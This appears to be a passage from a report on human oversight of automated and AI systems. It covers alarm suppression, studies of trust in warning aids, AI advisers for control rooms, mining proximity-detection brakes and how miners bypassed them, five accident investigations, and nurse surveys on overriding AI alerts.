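Octave's *State-based alarming solves problems for coker unit* describes how this works at a refinery unit. The software monitors the equipment to identify its operating state, then loads the limits and priorities that engineers have chosen in advance for that state and silences the alarms they have marked as irrelevant to it. Flood suppression, a related method, temporarily removes the alarms engineers expect after a known event, such as the pump failure described above.

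Both methods depend on identifying the state correctly. If a faulty signal indicates that a tank is out of service while it is filling, the software could silence the high-level alarm when the operator needs it. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, warns that poorly designed schemes can leave alarms silent when they should be active. It recommends standard, well-tested software over custom code, which is hard to test and maintain, and notes that rationalisation often removes the need for suppression.

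### Alarm rates before and after redesign

Al-Mutairi, Isac and colleagues, engineers at a Kuwaiti refinery, describe an expansion that added 33 units and 200,000 alarm points. In one part of the plant, each of five operators received an average of more than 450 alarms an hour, or about one every eight seconds. Nobody can investigate a problem in that time, so the operators must have let most of these alarms pass.

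Redesigning alarm systems can greatly reduce the number of alarms. Automation World's *Emerson Helps Romanian Refinery Cut DCS Alarm Volumes by More Than 95%* reports a fall from more than two million alarms a month to fewer than 50,000. Even 50,000 a month is about 12 every ten minutes across the refinery, so at least 12 operators would have to share them evenly to meet the EEMUA limit. Automation World's *35 Percent Reduction in Alarms at an Oil Refinery* reports that engineers at Irving Oil reviewed more than 4,000 measurement points in seven weeks and removed 35% of the configured alarms. The average daily alarm rate on two units fell by 45%.

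These reports come from trade magazines, which have reason to feature successful projects. They are also weak evidence for the value of context. The Romanian refinery changed its alarm limits, priorities and suppression rules in the same project, so most of the reduction may have come from correcting bad limits. In a student thesis on an industrial site that had never managed its alarms, Snelgar estimated that fixing the causes of the worst alarms could cut the alarm rate by 40%.

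None of these figures shows that operators caught more real faults or that the plants had fewer accidents. To test whether operators catch more faults, engineers could stage the same ones in a simulator with the old and new alarm settings, and measure how many the operators find and how quickly.

### What people do when a warning system makes mistakes

Misses and false alarms should affect people differently, so researchers distinguish compliance (acting when the system gives a warning) from reliance (taking no action when it gives none). Alert fatigue reduces compliance, while omission errors come from too much reliance.

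*Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 68 people monitored simulated drones with a collision avoidance aid. The aid tended either to miss conflicts or to give false alarms. Participants complied more with the aid's alerts when it tended to miss conflicts, and relied more on its silence when it tended to give false alarms.

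Both responses make sense. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drone encounters are dangerous:

| | Aid that tends to miss | Aid that tends to give false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous encounters with a warning | 60 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Safe encounters with a warning | 9 of 900 | 360 of 900 |
| Chance of danger after a warning | 87% | 22% |
| Chance of danger when the aid is silent | 4.3% | 0.2% |

People should respond immediately to a warning from the first decision aid, but the absence of a warning is less reassuring. With the second aid, they can relax when there is no warning and should check a warning before acting on it.

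Earlier researchers had not settled whether people respond this way because false alarms are easier to notice than misses. Jackson and colleagues made the two kinds of error equally noticeable and still found the difference. However, participants' ratings of their trust fell by similar amounts with both aids, so a survey that asked operators only how much they trusted a system could miss a large difference in how they used it.

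The result bears on the concern that people will assume all is well once a filter has removed most false alarms. State-based suppression reduces false alarms but slightly increases misses, so operators should come to rely less on the system's silence. But the participants could see the aid's misses. In a plant, a suppressed alarm may matter once in several years, and until then operators have no way to learn that a problem can occur without an alarm.

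People may also accept an error they have noticed because correcting it takes too much effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and those with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. The task was far simpler than running a plant, where checking a recommendation may mean comparing several screens during an emergency.

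### AI advisers for plant and grid operators

Newer systems point out a problem and also recommend what to do about it. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes an experiment in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. One group of participants worked from written procedures on a screen. The other group also had a box that showed the cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded, with a summary of what to do. Comparing the groups can show whether the advice helps overall, but researchers would have to deliberately include wrong suggestions to measure how well people reject them.

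*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision support systems used in a power grid control room. When part of the network is expected to carry too much power, the system offers operators several plans for relieving it, and they choose one and carry it out themselves. The paper recommends introducing such systems gradually so that operators can learn when to trust them, and notes that the systems still need better ways to measure how uncertain their advice is.

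Engineers have equations for how electricity flows through a power grid, so a program can calculate whether a plan would overload a line or push the voltage outside its limits. There is no close equivalent for testing a plan for a patient. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, describes experimental systems that use such programs to analyse the grid. These checks can remove physically impossible plans before an operator sees them, but not plans based on a wrong record of which lines are in service, because the calculation would use the same record.

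Testing these advisers realistically is difficult. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* reports a study of how experts used recommendations for contingency analysis, which means working out what would happen if a line or generator failed. The study took place in a replica of a grid control room in Washington State, with 16 operator consoles and a wall of 40 monitors. Because of COVID-19 restrictions, each participant worked alone, so the study could not show whether a colleague would have caught a mistake.

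Much of the work on AI advisers for control rooms is still about designs and test methods. The nuclear simulator study described earlier tested experienced crews, but its procedure system never failed. The evidence on how operators handle wrong advice therefore comes mainly from simpler tasks.

Context can also include what the operator is doing. In *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms*, participants kept a simulated tank between 20% and 60% full while watching a second screen for alarms from seven components. An eye tracker let the software acknowledge an alarm automatically when the participant was already looking at the reading that caused it. This could spare operators some needless interruptions, but people can look at a reading without taking it in, as the prescribing experiments showed. In that case, the software would remove an alarm that the operator still needed.

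### Mining machines that stop before they hit someone

A continuous mining machine uses a rotating drum to cut coal from the face of an underground mine. Its operator usually walks nearby with a remote control, in a dark passage with little room to move aside. If the machine turns the wrong way, it can crush the operator against the wall.

Proximity detection systems both warn people and stop the machine. Generators on the machine create a magnetic field, and each miner wears a tag that senses it. On one common system, when a miner comes too close, yellow lights flash on the machine and the tag beeps slowly. If the miner comes closer still, the lights turn red, the beeps speed up and the machine can no longer swing its conveyor or drive. The system cannot detect a miner who is not wearing a tag.

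*The Future of Mine Safety*, a review of collision avoidance, describes an industry model distinguishing systems that inform or advise people about a hazard from systems that take control of the machine. Only the second kind protects someone who misses the warning or has no time to act on it.

The US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) required most continuous mining machines to have proximity detection systems that stop the machine, with the last deadline in March 2018. In *Proximity Detection Systems for Continuous Mining Machines in Underground Coal Mines* (2015), MSHA explains that training alone had not stopped the accidents. It judged that proximity detection could have prevented 34 deaths and about 238 injuries involving these machines between 1984 and 2013. About half of the 863 machines in use already had a system by January 2015.

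MSHA forecast in its *Final Rule on Proximity Detection Systems for Continuous Mining Machines* (2015) that the rule would prevent 9 deaths and 49 injuries over ten years. The forecast is based on past accidents and depends on miners wearing their tags and leaving the system switched on.

The forecast would be difficult to check against later deaths because the deaths are rare. The 34 deaths amount to about 1.1 a year, and at that rate about one year in three would pass without a death by chance alone. Changes in the amount of coal mined could also raise or lower the number of deaths. Researchers would need many years of records and the hours each machine worked with and without a system. Injuries are more common, so researchers could detect a change in them sooner, but neither MSHA's forecast nor the interview studies of miners include data on whether injuries fell.

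### Needless stops and new dangers

Interviews suggest that the systems change where people stand. Haas and Rost (2015), in *Integrating Technology*, interviewed nine operators of continuous mining machines, who described standing in the danger zone less than before. But according to a later study by the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the new positions exposed operators to more dust and to coal falling from the walls.

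*Mineworkers’ Perceptions of Mobile Proximity Detection Systems*, by Bellanca, Swanson and colleagues, covers 217 workers at seven mines that had put the systems on vehicles for hauling coal and supplies. US law did not require the systems on these vehicles. More than 80% of the workers said the systems made it harder to work in the area, and nearly 70% had concerns about how and when the systems took control of a vehicle.

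Workers reported that needless stops happened anywhere from once a day to 15 times during a single cut of coal. Each stop jolted the driver. Some miners had to climb on and off vehicles more often, which increased their risk of falling, and others were thinking about the system instead of their work. Mechanics could not stand close enough to a running machine to see what was wrong with it.

These are workers' accounts from interviews of about ten minutes, so they are better evidence of which problems exist than of how much harm those problems do. The mines were also early adopters, and the workers had used the systems for only about a year and a half on average.

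Managers also had doubts. In *If the Technology Fits*, Swanson and Bellanca (2019) surveyed nine people who had led the introduction of these systems at two mines. Only two agreed that the system kept workers safe, although most found it easy to use. Some praised it for making miners stay further from the vehicles. Swanson and Bellanca warn that workers who find a system obstructive may take off their tags or disable it.

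### How miners got around the brakes

Accident investigations have found operators using overrides to save time. MSHA's *Fatality #8*, a report on a 2017 death in West Virginia, describes a remote control with an override switch for moving a machine out of danger when its emergency stop was jammed. Operators were using the switch to save time when they moved the machine between cuts. In the week before the death, they used it about 1,000 times for a total of 14 hours and 53 minutes, an average of less than a minute per use.

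The manufacturer had also set up the system so that the override turned off the warning lights and beeps, although the rule required a signal whenever someone overrode the system. The override therefore disabled both the brake and the warnings, and a miner who walked into the danger zone received no signal.

In MSHA's *March 5, 2026 Fatality*, the operator had bypassed the proximity detection system differently, by putting his tag inside the machine's conveyor, where the surrounding metal shielded it from the magnetic field. The machine could then move while he stood beside it, and it pinned him against the wall. Another operator told investigators that this was common practice. A foreman had seen the man do it a week earlier and told him to stop, but took no further action.

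Investigators tested the system afterwards, and it stopped the machine every time the tag was in its proper place. They concluded that it would have saved the man's life if he had worn the tag correctly. The mine now requires operators to wear the tag at chest height, where others can see it, and foremen to check it twice a shift. In a third fatal accident, MSHA found that the mine had not given operators a secure way to attach the tag.

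These reports cannot show how dangerous it is to bypass a system, because MSHA investigates accidents and not the thousands of bypasses that end safely. Those safe bypasses help explain the habit, since an operator who has pressed a switch hundreds of times without harm has little reason to expect harm the next time, and each bypass saves some time.

The 2026 accident also shows why such a system needs a bypass. The machine would not move while the rescuers' own tags were in the danger zone, so two of them had to throw their tags away before a third could free the trapped man.

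### Stopping only the dangerous movement

Engineers can give workers less reason to bypass a brake by making it more selective. NIOSH's *Proximity Detection Zones* describes a system its researchers developed that locates each miner and blocks only the machine movements that could hit that person. If a miner is standing to the left of the machine, for example, the system might stop it from turning left but still let it move in other directions.

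Carr, DuCarme and Smith, who worked on this approach, say it lets miners stand where they can see the work or avoid other hazards, such as vehicles and unsupported roof. They insist that it must be as safe as a system that stops all movement. Because miners can stand closer to the machine, it has less room to stop if the system gets their position wrong.

*Incorporating Worker Awareness in the Generation of Hazard Proximity Warnings*, a study of construction work, proposes leaving out warnings about hazards the worker is already aware of. A virtual experiment showed that this could reduce unnecessary alarms.

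The mining deaths show why an operator's awareness of a hazard is a poor reason to release a brake, even if it may justify silencing a reminder. Both operators knew the machine was there because they were driving it, but they needed protection from a movement they did not foresee or could not escape.

### Forklifts and trains

Forklift designers face the same choice between warning the driver and braking automatically. A forklift moving at 10 kilometres an hour travels about four metres in the 1.5 seconds a driver might take to react to an alarm. Automatic braking eliminates most of that distance, but a sudden stop with a raised load could tip the forklift or drop the load on someone. The mining studies cannot show whether warnings or automatic braking would prevent more injuries in a warehouse, where pedestrian traffic, speeds and sight lines differ.

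Drivers have less control over automatic train protection. Onboard equipment compares the train's speed with the speed limit and the distance to the next point where it must stop. If the driver does not slow down in time, the system applies the brakes.

The calculation is simple because the train follows a known track. At a steady deceleration, the stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. A train travelling at 160 kilometres an hour (44 metres a second) and slowing by 0.7 metres a second every second needs about 1.4 kilometres to stop. A driver who first sees a red signal 500 metres away cannot stop before it, however alert they are. The system must therefore act early, but measuring how many collisions it prevents would require accident records from comparable lines with and without it.

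### Why a brake is easier to justify than a blocked prescription

Engineers can often calculate industrial hazards from quantities such as how fast a tank fills or how far a train travels before it stops, but nobody can calculate in the same way whether a particular patient will bleed. A well-designed automatic brake should therefore be wrong less often than a drug alert, so people have fewer errors to correct by overriding it. The needless stops in the mines show that this advantage depends on sensors that work underground.

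Legitimate exceptions are also rarer than in hospitals. A patient may need two drugs that interact, but an operator seldom has a good reason to stand between a moving machine and a wall. Engineers can therefore plan for the exceptions, with a special mode for mechanics or a way for rescuers to release the machine.

Industrial workers also have less time to judge the output. A doctor can usually spend a few minutes checking an alert or calling a pharmacist, but a miner beside a turning machine may have a second or two. Engineers therefore often use interlocks, devices that automatically prevent a dangerous action, and leave alarms for problems that the operator has time to think about.

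Interlocks work best when stopping is safe. Stopping a mining machine usually only reduces production, while a patient whose treatment stops may get worse. But even in a mine, stopping a machine is sometimes more dangerous than letting it run. In interviews, workers told Bellanca and colleagues that when the roof falls at the coal face, a miner escaping on foot might come too close to a haulage vehicle, making it stop and leaving its driver in the path of the fall.

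## Accidents in which people overrode a system, obeyed it or could not stop it

After a serious accident, investigators reconstruct events from recordings, logs and interviews, sometimes second by second. Unlike override counts, their reports can show what people could see when they accepted or rejected a system's output, and whether they had a realistic chance of doing anything else. Some of the systems in the five accidents below gave advice or warnings, while others acted automatically and left people to intervene.

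### Three Mile Island: cutting back a system that was working

The nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had pumps that started automatically to replace lost cooling water. On 28 March 1979 they started as designed, but the operators reduced their flow. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, in *The Need for Change* (1979), concluded that leaving the pumps running would have prevented the damage to the reactor core.

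The accident began at about 4 a.m., when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A light in the control room showed only that the power used to open the valve had gone off, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

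About two minutes into the accident, the emergency pumps began adding roughly 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute. Within a few minutes an operator had cut the flow to less than a tenth of that because the water level was rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor. Operators had learned in training never to let the system fill completely, because they would then struggle to control the pressure. But steam soon began forming in the reactor and pushing water into the tank, so the level kept rising while the reactor was losing water.

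More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than two hours behind and at one point jammed. The instruments displayed the temperature and pressure of the cooling water, but nothing in the control room combined the two readings to warn that the water was turning to steam. In Endsley's terms, the panel supported perception but not comprehension, and the operators had never seen this combination of readings, even in training.

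The temperature in the valve's drain pipe could have shown the operators that the valve was open. An emergency procedure listed a temperature of 200°F (93°C) as a sign of an open valve. However, a slight leak had kept the pipe hot for some time, and the shift supervisor had seen readings of about 200°F in normal operation. He also expected the pipe to stay hot for a while after the valve had opened and closed. He therefore dismissed the high readings, which reached 285°F. The operators had learned from experience to discount this sign, much as prescribers learn to discount allergy alerts.

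Other investigations had called operator error the fundamental cause. The commission agreed that the operators had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but it also blamed their poor training, confusing procedures, the control room's design and the industry's failure to learn from an earlier event. In 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant had cut back the same kind of emergency cooling for the same reason. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors then urged it to send operators clear instructions, but it had sent none by the time of the Three Mile Island accident 13 months later.

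The commission also heard from an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who described a belief among regulators that "the operator was a force for good", so that leaving operators out of a safety analysis made it more cautious. That would be true only if operators never made things worse. In the override formula, this belief amounts to assuming that people never reject a right output.

### Milford Haven: a false valve signal among too many alarms

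On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven in Wales. As at Three Mile Island, operators had misleading information about a valve. The control system showed the valve as open when it was shut, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive.

The control room screens did not give the operators the overviews of the whole process they needed, and the number of alarms made their response less effective. The operators tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. HSE also criticised poor maintenance and a change the company had made to the plant without assessing the possible consequences.

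The operators could have prevented the accident by shutting down the unit, without having to override any automatic system, but the false valve signal hid the reason to do so. An overview that compared what entered each part of the unit with what left it might have exposed the error, because little or nothing flows through a shut valve.

Fewer alarms would have given the operators more time to think. Engineers wrote alarm guidelines after accidents like this one partly for that purpose. But state-based alarming could have made things worse if it had relied on the same false valve signal.

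### San Francisco: a wrong order that passed every check

HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015) describes a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease who went into the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco, in July 2013 for a routine colonoscopy. A nurse gave him 38½ tablets of Septra instead of the one he was due to take. Septra is a brand of the antibiotic that the Philadelphia trial tried to keep patients from taking with warfarin. The fullest public account comes from Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine at the same university, who interviewed the staff involved for his book *The Digital Doctor*. It is not an official investigation.

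EyeWorld reports that the software's default dose unit for children under 40 kilograms was milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Someone entered a number meant as the total dose in milligrams, and the software multiplied it by the boy's weight. This turned one tablet into 38½, so he must have weighed about 38½ kilograms. If he had been two kilograms heavier, the default would not have applied. The software used context, his weight, to choose a unit that is usually safer for small children, but here that choice caused the error.

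The software detected the overdose and showed an alert, but the doctor confirmed the order and the pharmacist processed it. The hospital required a pharmacist to approve such orders before they reached a nurse, according to O'Reilly's book extract *The Pharmacist*. According to Wachter in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015), staff saw what they expected, recognising the number as correct and missing the unit beside it.

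The order then went to a dispensing robot, which packed the tablets without anyone looking at them. The hospital had bought the robot to eliminate human error, and it probably did prevent many mistakes in picking and labelling drugs. But the technology blog Rough Type argues that a pharmacist or technician filling this order by hand would almost certainly have noticed the quantity.

The nurse doubted the dose, but when she scanned the bar code, the computer confirmed that the tablets matched the order. WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that she told Wachter she had thought at the time what a good kid the patient was for taking all those pills. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

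A bar-code check compares the package with the order, so it can detect that a nurse has picked up the wrong drug, but not that the order itself is wrong. The scan would have matched whether the doctor had ordered one tablet or 38½, so the match gave the nurse no evidence that the dose was right. The pharmacist's approval did give her some evidence, but it was weaker than it looked, because the pharmacist had seen the same misleading screen as the doctor.

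In this case, the staff rejected a correct alert and then trusted a confirmation that had no bearing on the danger. Writers often cite the case as an example of alert fatigue, which is plausible because hospital staff receive many useless alerts. A misread unit would also explain the dismissal, since a doctor who believes she has ordered one tablet has reason to think an overdose warning is false. In an interview with UCSF (2015), Wachter called the digital system partly the "perpetrator".

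### Überlingen: two workable instructions that failed together

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and recommends a manoeuvre to avoid a collision. When two equipped aircraft come too close, TCAS coordinates its advice so that one climbs and the other descends.

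The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau, gives the sequence:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | A controller in Zurich begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | The Tupolev crew begin to descend. TCAS recommends that they climb and that the Boeing crew descend |
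| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the advice to climb. The captain answers that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report by radio that they are descending on TCAS advice. The controller does not hear them |
| 8 | TCAS recommends that the Tupolev crew climb faster |

The controller did not know what TCAS had recommended to either crew. He was working alone at two screens because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. He was also trying to arrange another aircraft's landing while the phone lines were down. He did not know that technical work that night had removed a visual warning from his screen. The warning would have alerted him to the conflict about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe received a warning just over two minutes before the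 collision but could not reach Zurich by phone.

The Tupolev crew's manual prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice. But another passage described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions, and TCAS as a help when a crew had no contact with a controller. The crew had taken a TCAS course but had never practised with TCAS in a simulator, because the simulators did not have it. They had a few seconds to choose between the TCAS advice and the conflicting instruction from the controller, who had told them about the other aircraft and then repeated his instruction.

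According to the BFU, the immediate causes were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the crew manoeuvred against the TCAS advice. The BFU also blamed the contradictory rules and the managers who had allowed one controller to work alone. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the international regulations were ambiguous, so national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently.

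According to the BFU, the controller's instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The TCAS advice would also have prevented it if both crews had obeyed. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the Boeing crew followed TCAS. The earlier formula for overrides does not cover this case, because it assumes that an output is right or wrong regardless of what anyone else does. At Überlingen, whether the Tupolev should have climbed or descended depended on what the Boeing was doing.

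The BFU concluded that crews must follow TCAS immediately, because they may not have time to check with the controller and the system makes sense only if all crews rely on it. This is an argument for removing pilots' discretion even if they usually judge well.

A near miss in Switzerland in June 2011 suggests how hard it is in practice to follow the collision-avoidance system TCAS rather than a controller. The Swiss Accident Investigation Board covered the incident in its *Final Report no. 2165*. According to a summary that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum, one crew followed TCAS at first, then switched to the controller's instructions. The aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles (about 1.1 kilometres) horizontally.

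### The 737 MAX: software that pilots could switch off but did not recognise

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down by adjusting the tail. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle at which air met the aircraft. If the sensor falsely indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and did so again after the pilots raised it.

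Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, as DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports. In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157, according to Key.Aero's *Ethiopian 737 MAX crash report criticised by US and French investigators*.

Pilots could stop MCAS with switches that cut off the motor moving the tail surface. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a crew had done so on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. A stall warning shook the captain's control column throughout that flight, and the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The crew countered several nose-down movements before noticing that the aircraft was making them automatically. The captain turned the motor off. When he turned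 it back on, the problem returned almost at once, which confirmed its source, and he turned the motor off for good.

The next crew did not work this out. HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* says Indonesian investigators found that neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training mentioned MCAS. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* says Boeing followed official American guidance when it assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. The investigators concluded that the crew did not understand what was happening or how to resolve it. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) summarises the nine contributing factors listed in the investigators' report, which include the reliance on one sensor.

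The Ethiopian crew had more information. After the first crash, regulators had ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions for this kind of failure but had not required formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The crew did turn off the motor. They then had to turn a cockpit wheel to move the tail surface, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. They switched the motor back on, against the instructions, according to Aviation Week's *French, U.S. Investigators*.

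Ethiopian and US investigators disagree about whether the pilots could have kept control. Ethiopia's report said that MCAS had made control of the aircraft "impossible". In comments published in AirlineRatings' *US NTSB Criticizes Ethiopian MAX report*, the NTSB replied that the pilots could have kept control if they had reduced engine power and used the electric switches properly to bring the nose back up. It also accused them of mishandling several warnings. The Ethiopian investigators attributed the departures from procedure to extreme stress, and argued that the assumption that pilots will diagnose a fault quickly can fail in an unusual emergency. The two sides also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The NTSB said a bird had probably struck it.

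The NTSB may be right that a crew following every procedure would have survived. That would show that the aircraft was controllable, but not that a typical crew would have controlled it during a stall warning, conflicting instruments and repeated nose-down movements close to the ground. Researchers could test this by putting many crews with the same preparation through the failure in a simulator, without telling them what to expect, and counting how many recovered.

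### Formal and usable power to intervene

A person has formal power over a system if the rules and controls allow them to reject its output or switch it off. They can use that power only if they recognise the problem, know what to do about it and have time to do it. In all five accidents, somebody had the formal power to prevent the harm.

| Accident | What would have prevented the harm | What made it difficult |
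|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Leaving the emergency pumps running, or closing a backup valve | A misleading light, and training that drew attention to the wrong danger |
| Milford Haven | Shutting down the unit | A false valve signal, too many alarms and no overview |
| San Francisco | Heeding the alert, or questioning the dose | A misread unit, and a bar-code check that could not test the order |
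| Überlingen | Following TCAS | Contradictory rules, and a controller who repeated his instruction |
| 737 MAX | Switching off the motor early, at a manageable speed | An unfamiliar system, several warnings at once and a wheel that was hard to turn |

More time would not always have been enough. The operators at Three Mile Island had more than two hours to close the backup valve, and the San Francisco staff could have phoned one another, but nothing convinced either group that they were wrong. The Tupolev crew had 36 seconds and knew exactly what the disagreement was, but did not know which instruction to follow. Only the 737 MAX crews had both too little time and too little understanding of what was happening.

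The missing information often existed somewhere. The drain pipe at Three Mile Island was too hot, the Karlsruhe controller knew about the conflict, and the instruments on the two sides of the Lion Air cockpit disagreed. Software that compared such signals could have helped, although a disagreement between two sensors is not enough to identify which one is wrong.

No single rule about whether people or the automatic system should have final control would have prevented all five accidents. The core at Three Mile Island would have stayed intact if the operators had been unable to cut back the emergency pumps. But if pilots had been unable to switch off MCAS, the crew who saved the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before it crashed might have crashed themselves.

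An override that operators formally have but cannot use in practice can also distort the account of an accident. When the cockpit has a switch, it is easy to conclude that the pilots should have used it. They can then become a "moral crumple zone" and take the blame for a system they barely controlled. However, the crew of the earlier Lion Air flight did use the switches successfully, without having heard of MCAS. Some pilots could therefore use them in some conditions, though one flight is too little evidence to tell how many.

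### Why accidents cannot settle whether overrides make people safer

Listing the signs that people missed before an accident can make a decision look more careless than it was, especially if the list leaves out the signs that pointed the other way. Investigators already know the outcome, and so do their readers. A reader of the Three Mile Island report knows from the second page of the account that the valve is open, so each high temperature reading from the pipe looks like an obvious clue. The supervisor, facing a hundred alarms, saw it as one more high reading from a pipe that was usually hot.

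Investigators must also choose which causes to emphasise. At Three Mile Island, the damage would not have happened if the valve had closed, if the operators had realised that it was open, or if they had left the emergency pumps alone. All three failures were necessary for the accident, so nobody can calculate each one's share of the blame. The purpose of a report also affects the choice. German law limits the BFU's purpose to preventing future accidents and excludes assigning blame or liability, so the agency has reason to stress whatever regulators and airlines can change.

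As with the mining investigations, the largest problem is selection, because harmless overrides rarely lead to a public inquiry. In 1977, operators at Davis-Besse cut back the emergency cooling, the same mistake that operators later made at Three Mile Island. It did no serious harm because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and they closed off the leak after about 20 minutes. The incident is well known only because of the later accident at Three Mile Island.

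Successful overrides are even easier to overlook. Suppose that people override a type of automatic system 1,000 times, and that these overrides prevent 100 accidents, cause 10 and otherwise make no difference. Investigators would have only the 10 accidents caused by overrides to study, although overrides had prevented 100. If the numbers were reversed, overrides would have caused 100 accidents and prevented only 10, but a collection of the five most instructive reports might look much the same.

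Case reports can still show how an override fails, and even one case can disprove the claim that human intervention only adds safety. Estimating whether interventions do more good than harm would require records of all of them, including those that no accident followed. Airlines and plants already record much of this information, since flight recorders and control system logs also run on uneventful days. But someone would have to judge what would have happened without each intervention, which is hardest when the intervention worked.

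## What clinicians say about overriding, and whom jurors blame

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, was caring for a patient with leukaemia when the hospital's software flagged him for sepsis. She was sure the alert was wrong and thought the software had not taken his leukaemia into account. She still drew his blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs, and the test was negative.

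Beebe told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2023 that hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol after a sepsis alert. She said she would have needed a doctor's approval to override it, and could have faced discipline if she was wrong. According to Becker's Hospital Review, UC Davis replied that its protocols are recommended, not required. It said that a nurse who doubts an alert should use clinical judgement and contact the physician, and that nurses do not face discipline for an override unless it is "blatantly against standards of care".

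The alert worked as a hard stop in Beebe's account but as a soft stop in the hospital's. Both may be sincere, because staff can believe a policy forbids something it allows. A nurse acts on her understanding of the policy, and the hospital's exception leaves her to guess how a manager would later judge a missed case of sepsis.

A blood test usually does little harm and untreated sepsis can kill, so testing may be sensible even when the alert is probably wrong. The negative result therefore does not prove that Beebe should have skipped the test.

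Following a protocol is harder to defend when the treatment is risky. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a sepsis alert at a Nevada hospital for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. The charge nurse told Adam Hart, another nurse, to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter, a sign that her kidneys were failing, and refused because the fluid could end up in her lungs. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. The hospital would not comment on the case but said that AI supports but does not supersede its staff's judgement.

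Hart objected to the treatment, and the alert itself may have been right. His refusal changed the patient's care only because a doctor with the authority to order something else happened to be nearby.

### What nurses report

National Nurses United (NNU), the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, surveyed 1,042 nurses in 2023. Becker's reports that 24% of them, or about 250, said AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interest. The figures on overriding cover only these nurses:

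| Could the nurse override the system? | Share of the 24% | Share of all 1,042 nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 17% | 4% |
| Only with a doctor's or supervisor's permission | 34% | 8% |
| No | 31% | 7% |
| No answer reported | 18% | 4% |

About one nurse in six had therefore encountered a prompt they disagreed with and could not freely override. The survey does not show how freely the other 76% could have overridden one.

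In early 2024, National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 of its members. Among those whose hospitals used scores to predict a patient's outcome, risk of complications or readiness for discharge, 40% said they could not change a score to reflect their own judgement. A nurse who cannot change a score may still be free to act against it, so the question is a better measure of whether nurses can edit scores than of how much control they have over care.

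NNU has a stake in these results. It used the 2024 survey to call for an immediate pause on AI in healthcare, and it bargains with hospitals over the technology. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes it as more critical of AI than other American unions. Members with a grievance may also be more likely to answer such a survey. Beebe is a representative of NNU's Californian affiliate, so her case and the survey are not fully independent evidence.

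Black Book Research, a market research firm, polled 202 nurses in August 2026. Only 38% felt safe overriding AI, according to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*. 57% said they had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 51% said managers used data from AI in performance reviews or coaching. A third were less willing to report a near miss, which could make it harder for a hospital to learn which alerts are causing trouble.

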